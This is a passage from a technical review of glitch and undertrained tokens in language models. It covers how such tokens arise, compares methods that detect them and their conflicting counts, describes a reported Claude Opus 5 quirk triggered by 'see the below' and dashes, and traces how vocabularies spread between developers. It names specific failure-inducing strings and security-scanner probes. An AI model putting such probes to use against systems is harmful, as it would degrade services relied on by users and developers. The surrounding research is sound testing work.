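### Filtered out or merely rare?

It is still unclear which of these sources produced GPT-2's famous strings. Rumbelow and Watkins conjectured that text containing the glitch tokens was filtered out of the training data. Lao Mein thinks this is unlikely for most of the tokens, and that they were simply rare.

Fragments are the best evidence for Lao Mein's view, because BPE makes them rare without anyone removing text. According to *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, " practition" also exists in the vocabularies OpenAI later made for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it can't be a quirk of GPT-2's corpus. Lao Mein also prompted GPT-2 with some of the r/counting usernames and got text laid out like Reddit posts, which might mean that the names appeared in Reddit posts in its training data. This is weak evidence at best, since GPT-2 continues many prompts in a similar way.

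The opposing view, which Lao Mein attributes to the essayist Gwern, is that OpenAI kept these entries out of laziness. Lao Mein was surprised that OpenAI had kept entries that are so easy to spot. A commenter in the thread *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* gives a similar explanation for GPT-4o, whose vocabulary includes many phrases from Chinese spam. The commenter guesses that OpenAI fitted the vocabulary to the corpus before cleaning it and never looked at the result. If the model had trained on that much spam, the commenter argues, researchers who extract memorised text from OpenAI's models would have found more of it.

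The comment rejects a more charitable theory, that ignoring spam tokens helps a model learn from the rest of a page without the spam distorting its other embeddings. Neither side has tested its theory, and an explanation of GPT-4o's spam tokens may not apply to GPT-2's username tokens.

Land and Bartolo's results suggest that whether a token is undertrained varies by model. They confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as undertrained in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, both of which use GPT-2's vocabulary, but not in GPT-2. The string was probably rare in GPT-2's training text and rarer still, or absent, in the other two. Other tokens, such as "EStreamFrame", may have been completely absent from the training text.

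This distinction affects how widely a weakness spreads. A string that one developer filtered out is a problem only in models whose training text also lacks it, whereas a fragment should be rare in training for every model that uses the vocabulary, because the merge rules keep it out of the token sequence. However, Lao Mein expects the much larger training sets of later models to include enough misspellings and odd line breaks to teach them most fragments.

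### Undertrained tokens that work

*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) separates undertrained tokens from "anomalous" tokens, which come from noise and encoding errors. Yi's token "nConsequently" belongs to both groups, so the distinction is based on origin and doesn't predict whether a token will cause problems.

Many undertrained tokens cause no glitches. Command R's unused emoji entries can't cause glitches in a conversation, because no text that a user types will produce them. Even tokens that users can type often work. When Land and Bartolo ran their test on all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo v1.7, 191 failed. Of the 993 that looked least trained, 818 passed and 175 failed. The other 16 failures were tokens that looked better trained. The test's prompts repeat the token many times, which makes copying easier, and Land and Bartolo acknowledge that a token can pass and still cause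 errors elsewhere.

Fragments vary too. In GPT-2, Lao Mein found that "ortunately" behaved like a glitch token, while " volunte", a more frequent fragment, did not.

A looser behavioural test gives a much higher count. Land and Bartolo put severely undertrained tokens at about 0.1–1% of a typical vocabulary. Tang and colleagues asked ten models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and labelled it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By that standard, glitch tokens make up 11.9% to 19.5% of each vocabulary.

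Language models are generally bad at counting characters, and between 15% and 29% of the labelled tokens failed only that task. Tang and colleagues reply that models pass it on at least 80% of their vocabulary, so the failures must be related to the particular tokens. But even without the counting and spelling tasks, models failed to repeat 7% to 10% of their vocabularies. Part of the remaining gap between the two studies may come from scoring, since Tang and colleagues required an exact match from one attempt, while Land and Bartolo allowed several prompts and counted only tokens that stayed below 1% probability in all of them.

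The model's ability also affects the count. By this test, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 22,026 glitch tokens and the 70-billion-parameter version has 15,878, although both use the same vocabulary. A token that only the smaller model fails on may have had plenty of training.

### Well-trained tokens that fail in odd pairs

Some failures occur when two tokens appear together, even though each works well in other contexts. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied tokens that hold only part of a character. Such a token can appear only next to one that supplies the missing bytes, so the model sees it in a narrow range of contexts. They suspected that the model would therefore handle it poorly in an unfamiliar pairing.

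One test phrase is the string "サーミ能", whose third character, ミ, takes three bytes. One token holds "サー" and the first two bytes of ミ, and the next holds its last byte and "能". The string is valid text and the tokenizer does split it this way, but this mix of Japanese katakana and a Chinese character is unlikely to occur in training. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 such incomplete tokens, which can form about 71,000 valid pairs.

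To rule out undertraining, Jang and colleagues ranked each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's measures and used only tokens from the better-trained half. They tested up to 100 pairs per model in four prompts each, counting a failure only if the model couldn't repeat the phrase in any of them. For comparison, they made pairs of complete tokens with slightly less training. They also retested the original phrases after splitting them at character boundaries, so that ミ was separate from its neighbours.

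| Model | Pairs of incomplete tokens: failures | Pairs of complete tokens: failures | Same incomplete-token phrases, cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 52 of 71 | 1 of 71 | 1% |
| Command R | 49 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 55% |

The last column is the most informative because recutting keeps the text the same. The complete pairs matched the others in training but not in their mixture of scripts, so comparing them can't rule out the strange text itself as the problem. Recutting also gives the model more tokens, in a sequence its tokenizer would never produce, but four of the five models did better. For those four, much of the difficulty comes from how the tokenizer cuts the phrase, though EXAONE still failed on half the phrases. Command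 R did slightly worse, which Jang and colleagues could not explain.

"Well trained" here means only that a token is in the upper half of a ranking based on embeddings, so some of these tokens may have been fairly uncommon. A search for undertrained tokens would probably still miss them. Calling either token in such a pair a glitch token would also be misleading, because the combination causes the failure.

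### Claude Opus 5 and "see the below"

In late July 2026, users found that Anthropic's new model Claude Opus 5 sometimes gave bizarre answers to the words "see the below" followed by a dash. It wrote stories, fragments of proofs, and messages that seemed to come from other people. Tang and colleagues cite the case as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models.

The report they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) by the LessWrong user Hruss, explains it differently. Hruss first thought that Claude was revealing other users' prompts, but concluded that it was treating the message as unfinished and continuing it, as a base model would. A request to "see the math proof below" produced a proof, and "see the story below" produced a story. The same kind of request seemed to work on the earlier Opus 4.8.

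The blog Austin's Nerdy Things tested a related trigger in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), using 649 requests through Amazon's service and 720 through Anthropic's own. Three dashes or two hash signs, which both have a meaning in the formatting language Markdown, often produced a whole document. Two dashes and the HTML tag for a horizontal line did not. When the message was the start of a file header ending in the word "post", some answers began with "_id" or "_title", completing the word as "post_id" or "post_title". A damaged embedding is unlikely to explain this, since the model must have read the word correctly to continue it.

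Context also made a large difference. Without any instructions from the developer, three dashes produced documents in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. With a short instruction telling Claude that it was chatting with a user, they produced none in 24 attempts, although "You are a helpful assistant" was not enough to prevent them. The blogger had Claude run the tests in a single day, and many of the samples were small, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

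*What Claude Saw Below* (2026), by a researcher who generated several hundred of these responses, also favours the unfinished-prompt explanation. When Claude's memory feature was on, the responses included details of the researcher's life and work, so the model was evidently using whatever context it had to predict what might come next. The responses were also full of Claude's usual phrases, so they are unlikely to be leaked messages from other users.

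None of these tests points to a particular vocabulary entry that Claude can't read, because the words are ordinary, several different symbols have the same effect, and adding a sentence of context removes it. On this evidence, Claude failed to recognise where the user's message ended, so Tang and colleagues' citation doesn't support their claim about glitch tokens. Anthropic had made no public comment when *What Claude Saw Below* appeared. Its author had been unable to trigger the behaviour reliably in Opus 5 since 2 August, though it still occurred more often in Opus 4.8.

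## Methods for finding undertrained tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins made their list by asking a model to repeat every entry in its vocabulary. That still works, but it is slow when a vocabulary has 250,000 entries, and a failure to repeat a string doesn't show that the string was rare in training. Most later methods use two steps. A fast search ranks the entries by how suspicious they look, then a test on the model is used to determine which ones to count. Most of the new ideas are in the search, but the choice of test affects the totals more. For one small model, the totals range from 20 to 6,425 tokens.

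### Checking that text can produce each entry

Land and Bartolo begin with the tokenizer alone. They decode each entry's ID into text, run the text back through the tokenizer, and check whether they get the same ID. For example, if entry 900 stands for "42" but the tokenizer splits all numbers into single digits, encoding "42" gives the tokens for "4" and "2", so entry 900 is unreachable.

This check can't handle tokens that hold only part of a character, because they don't decode into valid text. Land and Bartolo put these in a separate group. They also list special tokens separately, such as the start-of-text marker, which they recognise by their angle or square brackets. They then exclude the partial-character and unreachable tokens from the procedure, because a program can't easily write test prompts for them. The final counts therefore omit some tokens that are certainly untrained, such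 as Command R's unused emoji.

The check needs no language model and often exposes configuration errors. In Google's Gemma and 01.AI's Yi, it flagged the entries for HTML tags, which the tokenizers couldn't use because they split the tags up first. Google released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem.

Unreachable tokens can still be trained. OLMo v1.7 has over 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, yet many of them occur in its training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in the tokenizer software, so the developers presumably tokenized the training text with an older version that still produced these tokens.

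### Ranking tokens by their embeddings

The second step ranks the remaining tokens by how undertrained they look. The measure depends on whether the model has tied embeddings.

For models with untied embeddings, Land and Bartolo identify undertrained tokens by the norm of their input embeddings, since the embeddings of tokens absent from training either shrink or stay at their small starting values. This measure needs no examples of untrained tokens. It also avoids flagging markers that a model receives as input but never has to output, because training updates their input embeddings.

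For tied embeddings they use direction, because the output embeddings of absent tokens all drift the same way. They first collect some entries that the model almost certainly never saw. These can be spare entries with names like "unused_token123", or the byte values that UTF-8 never uses. Some models also have more embedding rows than their tokenizer has tokens. GPT-J, for example, has 50,400 rows for a vocabulary of 50,257. The average of the *n* collected output embeddings is the reference vector:

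*u*<sub>ref</sub> = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *u<sub>i</sub>*

The score of token *j* is the cosine distance between its output embedding and this reference:

*C<sub>j</sub>* = 1 − (*u<sub>j</sub>* · *u*<sub>ref</sub>) / (|*u<sub>j</sub>*| |*u*<sub>ref</sub>|)

The cosine distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. For example, if a model's embeddings had only two numbers each, and two known unused entries were at (−2.2, 0.8) and (−1.8, 1.2), their average would be (−2, 1).

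| Token | Output embedding | Dot product with (−2, 1) | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0.6) | 2.6 | 0.003 |
| B | (−0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| C | (1.5, 1) | −2 | 1.50 |

Token A's vector is half as long as the reference vector but points in almost the same direction, so A is the most suspicious. Token C's vector points in a very different direction, so training must have moved it for some other reason. The score ranks the tokens but has no natural cut-off, so it can't determine whether B is undertrained.

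Land and Bartolo also tried Euclidean distance instead of direction, and two corrections for any drift that all the embeddings share. In GPT-2 Medium, every version led to the same 49 confirmed tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, whose embeddings are all very similar, the totals ranged from 2,889 to 3,310. No version was consistently better, so they kept the simplest.

### Confirming the candidates with prompts

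In the third step, Land and Bartolo take the 2% of tokens that rank as least trained and test each one on the model with three prompts. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows about twenty identical examples before leaving the last output blank. The second is a conversation in which an assistant explains what a phrase means, starting with the made-up word "edslfkj", and the model has to begin an answer about the tested token. The third repeats the token many times in a row.

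The model writes three tokens after each prompt. Land and Bartolo take the highest probability it gives the target token at any of those positions, across all three prompts, and count the token as confirmed as undertrained if this is below 1%. An ordinary token should score close to 100% on at least one prompt. The prompts also differ in their quotation marks and spacing, so that a token doesn't fail just because the model left out its leading space or merged punctuation into it.

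The test is deliberately hard to fail, so it misses milder problems. It can also give false alarms. Land and Bartolo mention models so biased toward English that they translate a foreign word instead of repeating it. They consider the embeddings better evidence than the prompts for start-of-text markers.

OLMo v1.7, with its known token counts, provides the best check of the whole procedure. Of the 191 tokens that the prompts confirmed among all 49,575, 175 were among the 993 most suspicious, so a fiftieth of the work found 92% of them. About one in six candidates was a real case, compared with one in 3,000 among the rest. (Their main results list 178 for OLMo. Depending on the embedding measure, the count varied from 175 to 179.)

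OLMo is only one model and has few undertrained tokens, so the 2% cut-off may work less well elsewhere. The cut-off also means the method can't report more than 2% of a vocabulary as undertrained. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, testing confirmed 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates (83%), so there are probably many more undertrained tokens beyond the cut-off.

### Clusters of neighbouring tokens

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested all 182,517 entries of three vocabularies on seven models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2, and found 7,895 glitch tokens. When they plotted the embeddings of the smaller Llama 2, the glitch tokens tended to lie close together. Their tool, GlitchHunter, uses this pattern to avoid testing every token.

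GlitchHunter links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The Leiden algorithm then divides this network into densely connected groups. The tool tests a random 5% of each group on the model and keeps only the groups in which at least one sampled token fails. It repeats the process on the remaining tokens until it eliminates no more groups.

Li and colleagues report that, on average across eight open models, 99.4% of the tokens the tool reports are glitch tokens (precision), and it finds 63.2% of all glitch tokens (recall). It probably misses the rest because one unlucky sample is enough to discard a group along with every glitch token in it. A run took between 41 and 124 minutes, while testing the whole vocabulary took 4 to 11 hours.

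They also grouped the embeddings and reported the group nearest the centre as glitch tokens, an approach close to Rumbelow and Watkins's original clue. Only 30% of the reported tokens were glitch tokens, and the method found 24% of all glitch tokens.

Something is wrong with the recall figures, though. Another comparison picks half the vocabulary at random, which should catch about half the glitch tokens. Averaged over 100 runs, it caught only 39%, with similar results for all eight models. Chance can't explain a gap that large and consistent. The list of correct answers may have included tokens that the random draw could never select, in which case GlitchHunter's own recall could also be wrong.

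### Signals inside the model

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, looked beyond the embeddings to the model's intermediate layers. While the model read a prompt containing the token being tested, they recorded attention values, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, and values from the blocks that transform each token's vector between attention steps. In Llama 2, the values for ordinary tokens clustered tightly, while those for glitch tokens were scattered. The difference was largest in layers 19 to 31, near the output.

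The detector learns this difference from examples. Zhang and colleagues label a small sample of tokens by asking the model to repeat them, compress the recorded values into fewer numbers, and train a simple classifier on the result. The classifier then sorts the rest of the vocabulary. Across five models, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 out of 1. They report that the detector took about 40% less time than earlier ones.

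A detector like this is limited by the accuracy of its labels. Zhang and colleagues labelled tokens using a single repetition prompt, which classed 6,425 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, or a fifth of the vocabulary, as glitch tokens. These probably include many strings that the model has learned but does not reliably repeat. The classifier might also partly be recognising types of text, since nearly half of the glitch tokens that Li and colleagues found in the same model contain characters outside the basic English set.

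### Looking for uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, dropped the assumption that glitch tokens have unusual embeddings. Their method, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, looks for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write when a prompt tells it to repeat them. They measure this uncertainty by the entropy of the model's prediction:

*H*(*t*) = −Σ<sub>v</sub> *P*(*v* | *t*) log *P*(*v* | *t*)

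Here *P*(*v* | *t*) is the probability the model assigns to vocabulary entry *v* when prompted to repeat token *t*. The entropy is 0 if all the probability is on one entry, 0.69 if it is split evenly between two, and 1.39 if split evenly between four.

Computing this for every token would be as slow as testing every token, so GlitchMiner estimates it. Starting from token *t*<sub>0</sub>, the program computes the entropy and its gradient with respect to the embedding. For a nearby token *t* with embedding *e<sub>t</sub>*, the estimate is

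*H*(*t*) ≈ *H*(*t*<sub>0</sub>) + ∇*H*(*t*<sub>0</sub>) · (*e<sub>t</sub>* − *e*<sub>*t*<sub>0</sub></sub>)

This straight-line approximation gets worse with distance, so the program considers only the 32 nearest unchecked tokens. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. In the experiments, searching larger neighbourhoods generally found fewer glitch tokens, and the starting token made little difference.

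Wu and colleagues classified a token as a glitch token if the model answered all three of their repetition prompts incorrectly. They gave each method the same number of tests and counted the glitch tokens it found. The table shows the results after 2,000 tests for four of their ten models.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo's ranking | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
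| Llama 2 7B | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Mistral 7B | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Average of all ten | 93 | 886 | 980 |

On average, GlitchMiner found 11% more glitch tokens than Land and Bartolo's ranking. Its advantage was proportionally largest on Llama 2 and Mistral, which have small vocabularies and few severely undertrained tokens. The scoring counts any token that the model can't repeat, whatever the reason, while Land and Bartolo's ranking is meant to find only undertrained ones. Some of the additional tokens GlitchMiner found were therefore probably adequately trained.

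GlitchHunter did far worse in this test than in its original evaluation. Li and colleagues reported that it found about 1,494 glitch tokens in the chat version of Llama 2 7B with no false positives. Wu and colleagues found 126 with it in 2,000 tests on what appears to be the same model. GlitchHunter produces a set rather than a ranking, so a fixed number of tests may not suit it, and the two groups defined failure differently. Even so, its reported precision evidently doesn't carry over to another test.

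Waligóra (2024), in *AnomaLLMy*, applied a similar idea to GPT-4, whose weights are secret. At the time, OpenAI's paid service returned the five most probable next tokens with their probabilities. Waligóra sent GPT-4 each entry in its vocabulary with the instruction to repeat it exactly, and read off the probabilities for the first token of the answer. On average the top prediction had a probability of 97.85%. He flagged an entry if any of these conditions held:

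- the entropy of the top five predictions was above 1;
- tokens outside the top five had a combined probability above 10%;
- the top two predictions were less than 50 percentage points apart.

This flagged 1,621 entries. Waligóra then had GPT-4 repeat each one ten more times with some randomness, ignoring differences in spacing and capitals. GPT-4 got 1,143 right every time, and he counted these as false positives. Many were entries such as "project" preceded by a tab, where GPT-4's only uncertainty was over spacing or capitals. Of the other 478, it got 413 wrong in most attempts and 65 only occasionally. The study cost $24.39 and took about 20 hours, mostly because OpenAI limits how quickly users can send requests.

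Methods based on uncertainty can miss glitch tokens because a model can be confidently wrong. When janus asked text-davinci-002 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", the model gave "dis", the start of its wrong answer, a probability of 99.99%. That prediction meets none of Waligóra's three conditions, so his first scan would have classed the most famous glitch token as normal in that model. He could have avoided this without any extra model runs by also comparing the top prediction with the input. GlitchMiner would count such a token as a glitch token if it tested it, but its search favours uncertain tokens and might never do so.

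### Using only the model's answers

Many commercial models provide neither weights nor probabilities, so outsiders can test them only through the text they generate. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (USENIX Security 2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues introduced GlitchQuiz, a set of tests inspired by how people learn a language. They claim that it detects glitch tokens better than existing methods.

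*GlitchPatch*, from the same group, takes its repeating, spelling and counting tasks from GlitchQuiz. Tang and colleagues ran these tasks on every vocabulary entry at temperature 0. The model had to spell out each entry's characters in the right order and count them exactly. If an entry couldn't be decoded into characters, the model had to list and count its bytes instead.

Such a test covers every vocabulary entry, so it can't miss a token because of a poor search. However, it takes a lot of computation. For Qwen3.8, with 248,320 entries, the three tasks require about 745,000 answers.

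Land and Bartolo used a simpler method for commercial models. They guessed which tokens were likely to be undertrained and asked the model to reformat a Python list of "passwords" containing them, with a warning to copy each one exactly. They found that this prompt gave fewer false alarms than others. To choose candidates for Anthropic's Claude 2.1, they searched the published Claude 2 vocabulary for long entries that are part of even longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" inside "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Claude 2.1 mishandled some of these, but none affected the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different tokenizer. This method can show that a model has glitch tokens but not how many.

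Security testers can also use ready-made lists. garak, a program that scans language models for known weaknesses, includes a test that prompts a model to repeat strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". The strings largely match those Rumbelow and Watkins found in GPT-2's vocabulary. A model with a different vocabulary will usually receive each string as several ordinary tokens and repeat it easily, so passing the test is weak evidence that the model's own vocabulary has no glitch tokens.

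### What each method needs and what it misses

The figures below come from each method's own study, except for GlitchMiner's false alarms, which are calculated from its average score. False alarms are candidates that the search picked out but the final test rejected. The rows aren't directly comparable because each study used its own test.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | False alarms | Misses |
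|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Weights and probabilities | Three prompts for 2% of the vocabulary | 818 of 993 in OLMo v1.7 | 16 of 191 in OLMo v1.7 |
| GlitchHunter | Embeddings and answers | 41 to 124 minutes per model | None in seven models, 4% in the eighth | About 37% |
| GlitchProber | Internal activations and a labelled sample | About 40% less time than earlier detectors | F1 of 0.86, which covers both errors | See left |
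| GlitchMiner | Weights, gradients and probabilities | Set by the user, for example 2,000 tests | About half of the 2,000 tests | Unknown |
| AnomaLLMy | Five highest probabilities | $24.39 and 20 hours for GPT-4 | 1,143 of 1,621 | Unknown, but includes confident errors |
| GlitchQuiz tasks | Answers only | Three answers for every entry | No separate check | Only problems that the three tasks don't reveal |

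A search can tolerate many false alarms if the final test removes them and takes little compute. Misses are a bigger problem because the user never learns about them. Counting them requires testing the whole vocabulary, and only Land and Bartolo did this for a model whose true token counts they also had.

For a developer who has the weights, Land and Bartolo's method is therefore the best supported. It can also be used before a model is finished, and they recommend checking for undertrained tokens after a small trial training run, when the tokenizer is still easy to change. Someone who can only send prompts has to choose between testing every token, which takes many prompts, and testing only candidates found in an open model with the same vocabulary.

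### Why the counts differ so widely

Land and Bartolo's estimates of 0.1–1% and Tang and colleagues' October 2026 estimates of 11.9–19.5% come from different models. But several of the studies include the same two older models, which both have vocabularies of about 32,000 entries, so comparing results on those models keeps the vocabulary roughly constant.

| What counts as a glitch token | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
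|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo: probability below 1% in all three prompts, top 2% of candidates only | 20 (0.06%) | 53 (0.2%) |
| Wu and colleagues: wrong prediction in all three prompts, first 2,000 tests only | 532 (1.7%) | 302 (0.9%) |
| Li and colleagues: failure on tasks with worked examples | about 2,300 (7%) | about 1,000 (3%) |
| Tang and colleagues: failure to repeat, one attempt | not tested | 3,058 (10%) |
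| Tang and colleagues: failure to repeat, spell or count | not tested | 6,240 (20%) |
| Zhang and colleagues: failure to repeat, one attempt | 6,425 (20%) | no count given |

The figures for Li and colleagues are calculated from their hits and recall, so the doubts about that recall apply to these figures too. Land and Bartolo tested the base version of Llama 2, while the others tested the chat version, and the Mistral versions also differ. But such differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 20 tokens and 6,425.

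The prompt seems to matter more than the number of tasks. On the chat version of Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues found nearly three times as many glitch tokens with one repetition prompt as Li and colleagues did with repetition, spelling and counting together. Li and colleagues' prompts included three worked examples and the opening words of the answer, which showed the model exactly what form the answer should take. Zhang and colleagues asked the chat model to repeat the token and "return it back to me". A chat model can fail this request for many reasons unrelated to the token's training, for instance by correcting a fragment into a full word.

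(Li and colleagues are also inconsistent about their own definition. Their introduction credits the 7,895 tokens to the repetition task, while their methods section counts a token that fails any of the three.)

The number of attempts a model gets also matters. Land and Bartolo rule a token out if any one of three prompts gives it a probability above 1%, even when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues also require only one success in three prompts, but the most likely answer must be correct. Tang and colleagues allow one attempt at each task. They also require an exact match, unlike Waligóra, and include partial characters, which Land and Bartolo removed before testing.

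A measurement by Li and colleagues suggests that the broader definitions include many well-trained tokens. They counted how often their glitch tokens occur in three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. On average, the tokens made up more than 2% of the text. For Vicuna, a model derived from Llama, they made up 6.7% of one collection, which is more than their share of the vocabulary. A few very common tokens may account for most of this, but a severely undertrained token should hardly occur at all. Vicuna spelled one of its glitch tokens, "doesn", as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n", but rarity can't be the cause of that error. GPT-4's list includes an insult that the model declined to repeat, which is a refusal rather than a misreading.

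So the two estimates don't really contradict each other. Land and Bartolo's range is a cautious estimate of how many tokens a model has barely learned, and probably too low for vocabularies such as Qwen1.5's. Waligóra used a different method and found 478 tokens, about 0.5% of GPT-4's vocabulary, which supports the range's order of magnitude. Tang and colleagues measured how many tokens lead to at least one error in three short exercises. Their figure may matter to someone who needs exact copying or spelling, but it is a poor estimate of how many tokens are undertrained.

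### Should failing to count letters qualify?

The counting task seems reasonable because a model has to learn spelling indirectly, so one that can't count a token's letters may not know which letters it contains. Li and colleagues argue that varied tasks reveal problems that repetition alone would miss, since a model could copy a token without knowing anything about it.

But a model can also miscount the characters in a token it has learned well. When Li and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B for the length of "findViewById", a common Android function name, it answered 11 instead of 12. For "Smartstocks", a Reddit username, text-davinci-003 answered 4 instead of 11. A test that accepts only the exact length counts both answers as failures, although the first looks like an ordinary counting error and the second suggests that the model didn't recognise the string at all.

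Tang and colleagues defend the task on the grounds that models pass it on most of their vocabulary. The failures could still be concentrated among long strings, which are harder to count even with plenty of training. Comparing suspected glitch tokens with ordinary tokens of the same length would test this, but they don't report such a comparison.

They tested a smaller and a larger version of both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and the two versions of each model share a vocabulary. If a type of failure comes mainly from the vocabulary, the larger version should have nearly as many of those failures as the smaller one. The table groups the tokens by the first task they failed, in the order repeating, spelling, counting.

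| First task failed | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Change | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% | 23,464 | 21,740 | −7% |
| Spelling | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% | 11,688 | 7,820 | −33% |
| Counting | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% | 13,135 | 6,485 | −51% |

In both families, the larger model has about half as many tokens that fail only at counting, or fewer, while failures to repeat hardly decline. Counting therefore depends heavily on the model's general ability. A larger model might also learn more from the same few occurrences of a rare token, so some of the improvement could involve undertraining. But that should also help with repetition, which improves only slightly.

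On this evidence, a token shouldn't count as a glitch token just because a model miscounts its letters. Reporting the three tasks separately, as Tang and colleagues do in an appendix, would be more informative, as would treating a wildly wrong length as a reason for further tests. Dropping the letter-counting task wouldn't settle the dispute over prevalence, though. For Mistral 7B, the failures to repeat alone are still 58 times Land and Bartolo's figure, so most of the gap comes from what counts as a failure to repeat. Running both tests on OLMo v1.7, whose training counts are available, would show how many of the additional tokens are rare.

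## How the same vocabulary reached models from different developers

Meta's small and large Llama 3.1 models share a vocabulary, most of which came from OpenAI. Alibaba, Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI have also built on OpenAI's vocabulary. It includes strings that no one would have chosen deliberately, and a few of them cause failures in several of these developers' models.

### Three widely copied vocabularies

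The oldest line of reuse begins with GPT-2's tokenizer, which OpenAI kept for GPT-3, EleutherAI adopted for GPT-J, and Microsoft adopted for Phi-2, a small open model from 2023. EleutherAI and Microsoft trained their models independently, so GPT-J and Phi-2 share GPT-2's vocabulary but not its weights.

According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI trained this tokenizer on WebText, the collection used to train GPT-2, and later included WebText in GPT-3's training text. If so, the Reddit usernames probably appeared at least occasionally in both models' training text, which supports Lao Mein's view that the strings were rare rather than filtered out.

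EleutherAI created a second shared vocabulary when it trained a new tokenizer for GPT-NeoX on the Pile, the text collection it also used to train the model. The vocabulary is about the size of GPT-2's, with extra tokens for runs of spaces. EleutherAI also used it for Pythia, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for the first OLMo models.

The third and most widely copied vocabulary is cl100k, which OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI published its 100,277 entries in the tiktoken software. Stability AI modified it slightly for StableLM2, Alibaba extended it to more than 150,000 entries for Qwen, and Meta added 28,000 entries for Llama 3. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) also includes OLMo 2 in this group, so the Allen Institute replaced one borrowed vocabulary with another.

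Developers often extend an existing vocabulary instead of replacing it. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* gives distillation as one reason. In distillation, a new model is trained to match the token probabilities of an existing one, which is much simpler if both models use the same tokens.

### Telling copying from resemblance

Vocabularies can overlap heavily without copying, because BPE finds many of the same common strings in any large body of English text and code. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) found 13,324 of Llama 2's 32,000 entries in GPT-4o's vocabulary, including "river", "comments" and "Java". Llama 2 and Mistral share 24,184 entries, but Land and Bartolo describe their tokenizers only as similar. *TokAlign++* (2026) reports that Pythia's vocabulary overlaps with those of other models by between 6% (Gemma) and 33%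 (Llama 3).

Churchill and Skiena compared ten vocabularies using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of entries two vocabularies share divided by the number that appear in either. GPT-4, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 formed a clear cluster. Llama 3's vocabulary is so much larger than GPT-4's that their similarity would be about 0.79 even if Llama 3 had kept every GPT-4 entry.

Another of their measurements shows the inheritance more directly. They took 997 professionally translated sentences and divided the token count of each translation by that of the English original. The table gives the average ratio for six languages.

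| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.30 |
| Vietnamese | 2.47 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 4.83 | 4.83 | 2.56 |
| Hebrew | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.69 |
| Telugu | 8.44 | 8.44 | 8.44 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 15.33 | 15.33 | 15.13 |

OLMo 2's ratios are identical to GPT-4's, so its developers must have changed the vocabulary very little. Llama 3 needs far fewer tokens than GPT-4 for Chinese, Vietnamese and Hindi, but about the same number for Hebrew, Telugu and Shan. Meta's 28,000 added tokens evidently covered only some languages.

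### Extensions bring new weak entries

Extending a vocabulary keeps its old weak entries and can create new ones. Some new entries never occur in tokenized text because the old merge rules prevent the merges that would form them. In the earlier toy example, BPE learned to join "lo" and "w" into "low". Suppose a developer adds the entry "lowe" from another tokenizer, which built it by joining "lo" and "we". The extended tokenizer applies its old merges first, so the "w" becomes part of "low", the pair "lo" and "we" never occurs, and "lowe" is unreachable.

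*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) measured how often entries added to a tokenizer's vocabulary are unreachable, averaging over extensions for 70 languages. Adding 1,000 entries from a separately trained tokenizer to Llama 3's vocabulary left 4.5% of them unreachable. With 32,000 additions, the share rose to 10.2%, or more than 3,000 entries. Continuing BPE training from Llama 3's existing merges left no unreachable entries.

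Tokens that a developer adds to an existing vocabulary can also be undertrained, even when the tokenizer can produce them from text. Land and Bartolo found that Alibaba's additions for Qwen include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are valid but never occur in normal text. Meta's additions for Llama 3 include the undertrained token "krvldkf". Models built on GPT-4's vocabulary therefore share some undertrained tokens and have others that are found in only one model family.

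### Which recent models still borrow

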